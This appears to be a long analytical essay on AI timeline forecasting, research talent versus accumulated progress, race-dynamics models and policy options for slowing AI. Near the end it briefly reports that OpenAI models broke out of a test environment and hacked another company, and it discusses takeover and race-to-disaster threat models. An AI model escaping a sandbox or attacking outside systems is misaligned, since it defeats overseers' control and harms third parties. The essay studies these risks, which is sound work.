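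A researcher's salary can also be far below the value of their contribution. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and within a few years OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek had all built their models on it. Google had no reason to pay the eight inventors for what its competitors gained.

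## How forecasting models combine talent and accumulation

Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive leave out individual researchers. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain and predicted AGI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar calculations in about 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, allowing for better algorithms. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

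Researchers affect Cotra's forecast only through the speed at which algorithms improve. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives them a larger role, since labour is one of its inputs to hardware and software research. But the model includes only the amount of labour, not differences in skill. Its median date for AGI was 2045. Its median estimate of the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive labour to AI that could automate all of it was 3.6 years. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than the model's inputs assumed, and with newer data its median date for AGI is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

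Other forecasters extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, defined as the time a skilled human would need for them. Suppose AI can handle 16-hour tasks today, and a company could do without human programmers once AI can handle tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Task length would have to double about seven times, which would take two years and four months at one doubling every four months, or about four years at one every seven months.

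This calculation assumes that researchers' contributions, including the rare insights of the best of them, will keep arriving at the same rate. It doesn't imply that researchers are unimportant. Such assumptions often hold for a while. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared 62 technologies and found that steady improvement over time fitted the data almost as well as improvement that depended on cumulative production, because production had itself grown exponentially. If the supply of researchers or chips grows more slowly than usual, a forecaster who extrapolates from time alone will be too optimistic.

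Talent also enters these forecasts at the end, when the forecaster has to decide how capable an AI must be to replace a researcher. According to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a forecaster who extrapolates effective compute has to rely on "vibes" to decide how much would match the world's top AI researchers. Forecasters who extrapolate task length have the same problem. In late 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought that an AI would need to handle coding tasks of about 125 years before it could replace a company's programmers, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo put the threshold at three years. One defence of the higher figure is that long projects depend on tacit knowledge, which short tasks barely test. If task length doubles every four months, this disagreement alone shifts the forecast by almost two years.

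The length of task that AI can handle also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's if checking them takes little time and effort. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, AI can handle only a third to a half of the length it can on METR's. Researchers use their taste mostly on questions that take a lot of time and effort to check, so a trend that METR measures on checkable work could greatly overstate AI's skill at research.

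### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Unlike the forecasts above, it has a separate term for research skill. It simulates a leading AI company as AI takes over its coding and then the rest of its research.

The simulation divides coding into many tasks, each of which people or AI can do. AI contributes nothing to a task until it reaches a certain level of capability, and after that it becomes steadily more efficient. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones AI can't do soon limit total output. Suppose AI could do half of the tasks at no cost. The programmers would all move to the other half, doubling the labour there. At the model's standard setting, total coding labour would rise about 2.8-fold. If AI did 90% of the tasks, total coding labour would rise about 32-fold.

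The model then applies the parallelisation penalty by raising coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so four times as much labour counts as only twice as much. The 2.8-fold increase therefore counts as a 1.7-fold increase, and the 32-fold increase as a 5.6-fold one.

Labour and compute together determine experiment throughput, X, which is roughly how much experimenting the company gets done:

X = (α × C^r + (1 − α) × L^r)^(1/r)

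Here L is coding labour after the penalty, and C is experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65, since extra compute also has diminishing returns. The weight α sets the relative importance of L and C, and r is −0.155 in the median case. Because r is below zero, a shortage of one input limits the gain from adding more of the other. If labour and compute start with equal weight, quadrupling the programmers raises throughput by about 40%, quadrupling the compute raises it by about 54%, and quadrupling both raises it by about 120%. The forecasters are very unsure how strong this limit is. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

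The next step brings in talent:

research effort = T × X

T is research taste. A company with twice as much of it learns as much from 500 experiments as another company learns from 1,000. A separate simulation of takeoff defines taste more concretely. In it, a team with a taste of T picks T possible experiments at random and runs the best one. If the experiments' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a team with a taste of 1 averages 0.5, and a team with a taste of 4 averages 0.8. But if nearly all experiments are worthless and a few are superb, the team with a taste of 4 does almost four times as well as the team with a taste of 1. The value of taste therefore depends on how unequal the available experiments are, which the AI Futures Model doesn't represent separately.

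Research effort then improves software efficiency, S:

Ṡ = S^(1−β) × research effort

This has the same form as the innovation economics formula given at the start, with research effort in place of labour. The percentage growth of S equals research effort divided by S^β. The median settings imply a β of about 0.315, so once methods are ten times as efficient, the same effort produces about half as much percentage growth. S multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI is, and the cycle repeats.

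In the model, the company keeps every improvement it has made, but each one makes the next percentage gain harder. The equations follow a single company and have no term for what it learns from rivals. The forecasters set up the model with a rate of progress that already includes any such learning, so the model can't show what would happen if laboratories stopped publishing.

### One exceptional researcher among a thousand

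In the December version, the top researcher in a thousand had 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and a company's T was the average taste of its staff. In a company of 1,000 people, that average is about 1.094, compared with a median of 1. If the top researcher leaves, the average of the remaining 999 falls to about 1.091. Research effort drops by roughly 0.2%, and a year's progress takes less than a day longer.

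If the same researcher instead sets the direction for everyone, the laboratory's taste is 3.7, about 3.4 times the average. Research effort falls by 70% if the researcher leaves and someone of average taste takes over. But the laboratory would presumably promote its next-best researcher, whose taste would be about 3.38, and research effort would then fall by only 9%. The loss from the same person's departure therefore ranges from 0.2% to 70%, depending on how the laboratory makes decisions and whether it has a good deputy.

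The critic who objected that top researchers set everyone's direction was therefore questioning one of the model's most important choices about talent. One of the model's developers replied that the team had planned to try a rule other than the average but ran out of time. A proper model would have to track how much compute each person and each AI controls, which the developer thought would be complicated. The developer added that the model also ignores any benefit from combining human and AI taste.

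The forecasters adjust the model to match the progress companies are already making, so if exceptional people direct that work, the data already include their influence. The factor of 3.4 therefore doesn't mean that the forecasts understate today's progress. The rule affects the forecasts when the staff changes, and the largest change would be the arrival of AI with its own taste.

In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose taste it exceeds. The table shows how this would change research effort in a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, with throughput held constant. In the last column, one leader with a taste of 3.7 sets the direction until AI does it better.

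| Taste of the AI | Effort if taste is averaged | Effort if one leader decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human median) | 1.12 times | No change |
| 1.5 (top 16%) | 1.5 times | No change |
| 3.7 (top 0.1%) | 3.4 times | No change |
| 7.4 | 6.8 times | 2 times |

If research depends on the average taste of everyone involved, even an AI with mediocre taste helps, because it replaces people with worse taste. If one leader makes the decisions, improving the AI's taste adds nothing until the AI surpasses the leader. After that, each doubling of the AI's taste doubles research effort under either rule. Anyone who believes a few exceptional people drive progress should therefore expect AI's contribution to research decisions to come later and more abruptly than the model predicts.

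### Which assumptions move which date

The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its date depends mostly on assumptions about the length of tasks AI can complete, especially how fast that length is doubling, whether the doublings are speeding up, and what length is enough for an Automated Coder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that assuming a constant doubling time made his forecast five years later, moving it to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of recent models, about four months, the forecast became 2030.

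Differences in taste among human researchers have little effect on this date, because the mix of talent hardly changes before then and the trend already includes its effects. They have a much larger effect on the later takeoff, which is most sensitive to how fast AI's own taste improves.

Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. In the median case m is about 0.248, so with training compute held constant, taste doubles when software becomes about 16 times as efficient. By then each percentage gain takes about 2.4 times as much effort as before (16.4^0.315). Twice the taste isn't enough to make up for that, so the next doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last:

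next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If m were larger than β, each doubling would take less time than the one before, and research would accelerate even without more chips or better coding. This happened in 38% of the simulations that used Lifland's settings. In the others, the company could still reach superintelligence through growth in compute, though usually more slowly.

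Differences in human talent affect m because the forecasters measure AI's taste in standard deviations above the median researcher. The more human researchers differ in taste, the more each standard deviation adds. By a rough calculation, with everything else unchanged, m would exceed β if the top one in a thousand researchers had more than about 5.3 times the median researcher's taste, instead of 3.7 times. The evidence on taste is far too thin to rule out 5.3. In the model, whether AI research would keep accelerating by itself therefore depends on how much human researchers differ in taste, which nobody has measured well.

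The model also depends on extending the human scale of taste far beyond any human. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median's taste (3.7³). A critic said he had no idea whether anyone that far above the median would find research ideas 50 times better. The developers replied that the model caps taste, so growth slows as AI approaches the cap, but that the exponential is a good approximation near the human range.

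The estimate of β is another weak point. The NanoGPT speedrun suggested a β close to zero, but only for a narrow range of improvements to one small model. With β that low, even slow growth in AI's taste would make progress accelerate.

Computing power can slow a takeoff independently of research skill. When one user changed a setting for the growth of task length from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer then delayed the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two different ways, and both takeoffs lasted four years and two months. The developer's best explanation was that compute would be growing more slowly by then. A forecaster who saw only the slower takeoff could easily have attributed it to less talented AI researchers.

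### How the forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project's previous model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, put a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027 with its median settings. The December model put it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding, partly because the old model hadn't properly accounted for diminishing returns. Forecasting slower growth in staff and compute added about a year, as did including compute for experiments, which the old model had left out. Revised estimates, mostly about task length, added the last year, and none of the delay came from a changed view of exceptional researchers.

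Three months after the December model came out, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the forecasts had moved earlier again. His median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, this change alone would make his date about six months earlier.

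Kokotajlo also cited the team's comparison of real events with *AI 2027*, which put AI progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic pointed out that much of that figure was based on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The team itself estimated that AI had sped up research only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. In August the AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to 70–90%. It said the research speedup fell short partly because it had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

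The August 2026 update also added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, and thought an uplift of 20 would correspond to the Automated Coder. On those numbers, (uplift − 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table uses his doubling time and target but changes the starting point.

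| Current uplift | Basis | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR study | 33 |
| 1.04 | Lower figure from the same study | 44 |

Using Anthropic's figure instead of METR's changes the predicted date by 20 months or more. Both figures have obvious biases. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much their own product helps them. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part in the study.

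Anthropic's surveys are also poor evidence of how fast uplift is growing. They suggest a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo allows for some of these problems in his estimate of five months, but it is still a judgement.

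The AI Futures Project got similar dates from three methods, based on uplift, revenue and task length, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had made each estimate, but the same forecasters chose the settings for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing the settings.

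In the August update, Lifland also raised his estimates of the top researcher's taste, from 3.7 to 4 times the median, and of how fast AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3. If the December value of m was calculated from the older estimates, these changes raise it by about 16%. Each doubling of taste would then take about 7% longer than the last, rather than 20% longer. His co-author Brendan Halstead chose higher values for both estimates, 4.35 and 2.69. However, the team also began to account for the time needed to train a new model after researchers improve the software, which made takeoff somewhat slower.

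All these dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. They are also out of date, because on 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its forecasters expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone described at the start, to arrive in 2027.

### If research skill can be copied

A laboratory cannot copy its best researcher. If an AI had the same research taste, the laboratory could run as many copies as its chips allowed and use them for every research decision.

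In the same laboratory of 1,000, under the averaging rule, giving everyone an AI with a taste of 3.7 multiplies research effort by 3.4. If AI also gives the laboratory 100 times as much coding labour, the parallelisation penalty reduces that gain to 10-fold. The limited supply of compute then reduces the gain in throughput to about 2.9-fold, assuming labour and compute start with equal weight. Spreading one exceptional person's judgement through the laboratory would therefore increase research effort more than the hundredfold increase in coding labour would. The two gains together would multiply research effort by almost ten.

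The same calculation gives a smaller gain if one exceptional person already directs the whole laboratory. Copying that person's taste adds nothing, so only the 2.9-fold increase in throughput remains. The value of copying talent therefore depends on how well laboratories already spread the judgement of their best people.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes three ways progress could go once AI research is automated. If running more AI researchers in parallel has no serious limits, progress accelerates sharply. A moderate limit slows the acceleration, and a hard limit prevents it. The outcome also depends on how much companies could gain by investing in ways to divide research into parallel pieces. The penalty for parallel work that Lifland and his colleagues estimated for human programmers may not apply to AI systems, which could share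 notes instantly but might all have to wait for the same long training run.

Epoch AI notes that each copy could also improve its research taste much faster than a human can, and presumably wouldn't leave to start a competitor. A company that relied on copies would avoid the departures that troubled Meta, Google and Thinking Machines Lab, but it would still need to keep other companies from obtaining the model.

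But a thousand copies of one model are likely to share more mistakes than a thousand researchers with different ideas. If one copy dismisses a good idea, the others may too. In the earlier race for a discovery, the star was so valuable because all the ordinary researchers shared a mistake. The AI Futures Model has no term for shared mistakes, so it could overstate how quickly copies would find an idea that their training makes them overlook, even if it estimates their average taste correctly.

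Copying would also tie talent more closely to computing power. A laboratory with twice as many chips could run twice as many copies of an AI researcher or let the existing copies run more experiments. Two laboratories using the same publicly available model would have the same research skill per copy, so most of the difference between them would come from hardware, data and the people who still direct the work.

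### How good AI systems are at research

Part of the evidence that AI already has some research taste comes from companies that sell AI. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Anthropic compared the next steps that AI models proposed in real research sessions with the ones human researchers took. Claude Opus 4.7's suggestions were judged better in 50% of cases, and Mythos's in 60%.

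A 60% success rate is a modest lead. If the quality of the steps proposed by AI and by humans follows bell curves of equal width, the AI's average is about a third of a standard deviation higher. The comparison also starts in the middle of a project that a person has already chosen. Someone who is excellent at choosing the next experiment may be poor at deciding which problem deserves a year of work, and the second skill matters most if leaders set the direction for everyone.

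In August the AI Futures Project reported similar preliminary findings from an outside group, P-Zero Research, whose tests put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. The forecasters raised some of their estimates in response. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and AI does much better on work that is easy to check. If that also holds for research decisions, Opus 5 may be behind experts on the open-ended ones.

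Earlier studies show why it is important to test ideas in practice. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), specialists in language processing rated ideas from an AI as more novel than ideas from human experts. In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either the AI or a human expert. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, which eliminated the AI's original advantage. Both studies used older models, so they are better evidence about how to test research taste than about how much current systems have.

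AI did better at predicting results than at inventing projects. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave a specially trained system pairs of research ideas and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. The system was right 64% of the time on ideas in language processing, compared with 49% for human experts. Researchers could still come up with the ideas and choose their laboratory's direction while using such a system to discard weak experiments before using compute on them. This would raise the laboratory's taste in the model's sense.

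METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the overall effect. Its estimate that progress has become 1.9 times as fast and the fourfold coding speedup that Anthropic's staff reported could both be right. If labour and compute start with equal weight in the AI Futures Model, making programmers four times as fast multiplies experiment throughput by about 1.9. The match is partly luck, because the equal weights are an assumption, but the calculation shows that a laboratory could get a great deal of help with coding and still be limited by compute if research taste does not improve.

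None of these tests compares AI with an exceptional researcher over a whole research programme. A laboratory could give an AI and such a researcher the same staff and computing budget for six months, then have outside experts judge the results without knowing who had directed the work. One trial would be weak evidence, because luck accounts for most of the variation between individual projects. Running enough trials to average out the luck would use much of the compute that laboratories want for their own research.

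## What each view implies for risk

A small team that found the decisive method for AGI would be dangerous partly because nobody else was monitoring its work. Forecasters track spending on data centres, benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can complete, none of which would reveal that a few people had found a far more efficient kind of AI. Byrnes estimates that a team of thirty might need no more than a year to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence. Rivals and governments would then have at most a year to notice and respond, and nobody outside the team could check its precautions.

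A big lead also gives a team time to be careful. A team that is two years ahead can spend one year on testing and still finish first. If progress instead accumulates across many projects, they reach each level of ability within months of one another. Outsiders then get some warning, but a company that tests its model for an extra three months may lose its place. On Epoch AI's index, the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

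Computing power can produce either a large lead or a close race. A company with ten times as many chips as its rivals has time to spare even if everyone uses the same methods, and outsiders can at least see its data centres. Companies with similar budgets may finish close together even if one of them employs much better researchers.

Widely shared progress could also leave most people worse off even if no laboratory is careless. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected firms and their AIs to grow rich together, while Yudkowsky thought humans would have no part in the AIs' trade. Suppose workers earn 60 of every 100 units an economy produces. AI then makes the economy ten times as large but does most jobs so cheaply that workers' share falls to 3%. They now earn 30 units out of 1,000, half of what they earned before.

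Many people also own shares, land or pensions, and governments could tax whoever owns the chips. The outcome would depend on whether people who no longer produce much could keep their property and political influence. When an economy needs few workers, soldiers or officials, its owners have fewer reasons to listen to everyone else. This danger would probably develop more slowly than a sudden takeover, leaving more chances to correct it, but having many competing projects would not help prevent it.

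### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition erodes caution. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

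*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a model in which a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. An enmity of 0.4 makes a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If µ is 0.5, that point is twice the largest possible difference in capability, so a reckless team can beat a careful one no matter how much more capable the careful team is. If µ is 4, the point makes up for only a quarter of the largest possible difference. A high µ therefore fits a world in which exceptional people or large stocks of chips put some teams far ahead, while a low µ fits one in which shared results keep teams close together.

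Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, so all teams choose the same safety. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than a rival's win. But the team already wins one time in n, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is then

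1 − µ/(en), falling to zero once µ reaches en

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety. Writing q for en − e + 1, the risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)q) when µ is below q

qⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is q or more

If everyone knows every team's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team matters, and the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is e or more

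Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, and both know that team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.7. If A chose complete safety, B could win with a safety of just under 0.8, which it would prefer to letting A win. So A has to lower its safety, but only to its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. To overtake A then, B would need a safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. Letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B, so B has no reason to go that low, and A wins with a 60% risk of disaster.

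With a lead of only 0.05, A's safety would be 0.1 and the risk would be 90%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, A could afford complete safety. Averaged over all the capabilities that the two teams might have, the last formula gives

1 − 1/1.5 + 0.5³/1.5 = 0.42

The table repeats the calculation for other cases, all with an enmity of 0.5.

| Weight of capability (µ) | Teams | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
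|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Risk falls in every column as capability becomes more important. Adding teams raises it, except when µ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human participants, also links recklessness to being behind.

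In this model, risk is lowest when teams can't tell whether they are behind, because they then have less reason to gamble. Today's laboratories are closer to the last column, since they publish test scores and can try one another's products.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But sharing discoveries also brings the teams closer in capability, which can cancel the benefit. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the ratio of µ, the range of capability, to e, the level of enmity. If sharing halves both, the risk stays the same. A merger avoids this problem by reducing the number of teams.

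The model thus implies that a world of exceptional teams is safer than one of evenly matched teams. That conclusion depends on the optimistic assumption that any team willing to make the necessary sacrifices can achieve complete safety. A brilliant team working alone might take every precaution it could think of and still cause a disaster, and it would have fewer outsiders to point out what it had missed.

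### Whether rivals can stop together

The teams in that model choose once and can't react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can react to each other. Each firm's technology advances at the same speed until the firm stops for good. The danger comes from developing the most advanced technology, not from using it, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. A firm keeps developing while doing so raises its profits faster than it adds to the risk of losing everything.

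In one illustration with two firms, the market grows by 0.3 per unit of time as technology improves, and the danger starts at 0.2 and keeps rising. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop when the danger reaches 0.3, and the total chance of disaster by then is about 22%. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, pulling ahead becomes more valuable, and both may continue until the danger reaches 0.8. A rough calculation then puts the total chance of disaster at about 78%. The example shows how much risk rivalry can add even when both firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, though its numbers aren't estimates for AI.

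If a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because whoever stops first falls behind before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh also vary trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes that its rival is rational and not a firm that never stops. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might race to disaster or stop at once. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

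Faster information doesn't always help, because at moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. Only very fast detection removes the temptation. In the newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes that a slowdown would require ways to verify what companies report, as nuclear arms control did, and his own company would be among those subject to verification.

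In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research also advances, and firms can pace themselves to stay behind it. The paper finds that this restraint is harder to sustain if firms hide new capabilities until they release them. Firms in this model can respond when a rival speeds up, so each has a reason not to speed up if it expects rivals to notice. The 2013 result that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another comes from a model without such responses. Secrecy about unreleased AI models, such as the early version of Mythos Preview, would weaken firms' reason for restraint.

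### Whether closing the leading laboratories would delay AGI

In late 2023 an essay on the forum LessWrong urged OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to shut down, on the grounds that nobody knew how to build a powerful AI that wouldn't kill everyone. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, thought other companies would be slow to take their place. He argued that people who believed in AGI had founded the three laboratories when most researchers considered the idea disreputable and investors saw little profit in it. Without these laboratories, he wrote, businesses would move towards AGI without a clear plan and might take a few decades longer to reach it.

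His main critic read this as a claim that progress depends on lone inventors, and cited the telephone as a counterexample. The critic thought large clusters of chips had made modern AI possible, and that it had arrived about as early as it could have at a cost of roughly $1 billion per model. In the critic's view, someone would work out how to use more chips as long as manufacturers kept shipping them.

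Ruthenis compared AGI to the Manhattan Project, not to the work of a lone inventor. The project needed talented staff, leaders with a vision and an enormous budget in the same place. The race between Bell and Gray doesn't refute his argument, because one person with a workshop could build a telephone. The Manhattan Project is a better test, and it partly supports the critic. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had begun nuclear research programmes by 1943, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States, though spies helped it.

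The two sides moved closer as they argued. Ruthenis suggested that the first company to reach AGI would be the one with the highest product of computing power and understanding, so more of one could partly make up for less of the other. He agreed that limiting the supply of hardware would delay AGI more reliably than closing laboratories. When asked by the critic, he said he wasn't sure that a delay of decades was possible.

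Several companies outside the three laboratories have since come close to the frontier. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023. xAI's Grok 4 nearly matched GPT-5 in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only months behind American models in July 2026. Meta, which Ruthenis had dismissed because it couldn't match GPT-4, has since produced its Muse models.

These companies had help that a shutdown would have removed. DeepSeek and Moonshot knew from o1 that training models to reason would work. Meta hired many of its researchers from OpenAI, and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI before he founded xAI. But closing three companies in December 2023 wouldn't have erased their published papers, Meta's Llama models or the knowledge that people would pay for something like GPT-4. So if language models lead to AGI, a delay of a few years seems more plausible than one of decades.

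Ruthenis didn't believe that language models would lead to AGI. If AGI needs another idea, the success of companies that followed OpenAI's example is weak evidence of how soon anyone would find it. He also expected that companies that only scaled up language models would be mostly safe. But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company.

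The critic's confidence in hardware also needs qualifying. xAI apparently used far more compute on Grok 4 than OpenAI did on GPT-5, but got a lower score. Inflection AI had a great deal of computing power, and another commenter had named it as a serious competitor, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024. Even the hardware industry didn't immediately see how its chips could be used. One participant pointed out that Nvidia refused to give Geoffrey Hinton a single graphics chip in 2009.

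### Refusing to work

If exceptional people are the bottleneck, they could slow AI by declining to work on it. In the waiting-time model described earlier, the expected wait grows by about 11% if researchers responsible for 10% of a field's rate of discovery leave, but becomes ten times as long if those responsible for 90% leave.

One participant in the LessWrong dispute proposed a contract to get that many people to act together. If 90% of the engineers at each leading laboratory signed it by the end of 2024, all the signers would resign. Otherwise, each signer would receive $500. An engineer who expected the plan to fail could sign to collect the $500. But an engineer who thought it might succeed would be risking their career, and $500 is trivial compared with the stock awards that OpenAI gives its employees.

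The same participant gave a better explanation of why such a plan would fail. Anthropic's engineers tend to think their company is more responsible than OpenAI, OpenAI's engineers think the same of their company and DeepMind, and so on, so they all expect their own resignation to help a less responsible company. This is also the strongest objection to refusal in general. The people most willing to leave are probably the most cautious, and the colleagues who stay would still have the chips. Those who leave may also start new laboratories. Former OpenAI staff added competitors by founding Anthropic and Thinking Machines, which has since released a powerful open-weight model called Inkling.

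Many of the people a refusal would depend on signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Keller Jordan, who created the optimiser Muon. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day and counted 1,134 names, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. OpenAI's 330 signatories equal about 8% of the roughly 4,000 people it employed in 2025.

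In the letter, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. None of them threatened to stop working. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi emphasises that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. People could therefore sign the letter while disagreeing about whether the danger was already serious enough to act on.

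The letter says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In a comment quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, signatory Shantanu Jain of OpenAI similarly wrote that individual companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off with a more gradual change. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

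*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the letter but that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, which makes it hard to call the letter a protest. Earlier employee protests often achieved little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, about a 2024 letter, describes a pattern at large technology companies in which workers speak out about safety and the company dissolves their team and declares its work everyone's responsibility. A company can't easily do that to its own chief scientist. But some of the senior signatories could also slow their own companies without waiting for a government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just done so briefly when, according to Altman, the hacking incident forced it to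 pause training.

### Publishing less

Someone who thinks that progress comes from accumulated results might try to stop those results from spreading. Laboratories can withhold papers and model parameters, and try to prevent rivals from training on their models' answers. Willison reports that in July 2026 Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

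Limits on publication would mainly slow the followers, because the leader has less to learn from their work. In the race model, a wider lead lets the leading team take more precautions. Someone who thinks a few deep insights matter most also has reason to favor these limits, provided hardly anyone else is looking for the same insights.

The strongest objection to secrecy is that it hides danger as well as methods. Governments would get less warning, and a laboratory that couldn't see what its rivals were doing would have less reason to trust them. Even Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model risk is lower when teams know less about each other's progress, warn in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Laboratories could partly avoid these problems by publishing test results for their unreleased models while keeping their training methods secret. METR attempted something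 similar in its report on Anthropic, though the report was heavily redacted.

### Limiting hardware

Ruthenis and his critic both thought restricting chips would work better than closing laboratories. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. A chip shortage would also slow the search for better algorithms. The restrictions would affect brilliant and ordinary teams alike, so a government wouldn't have to know in advance which teams mattered.

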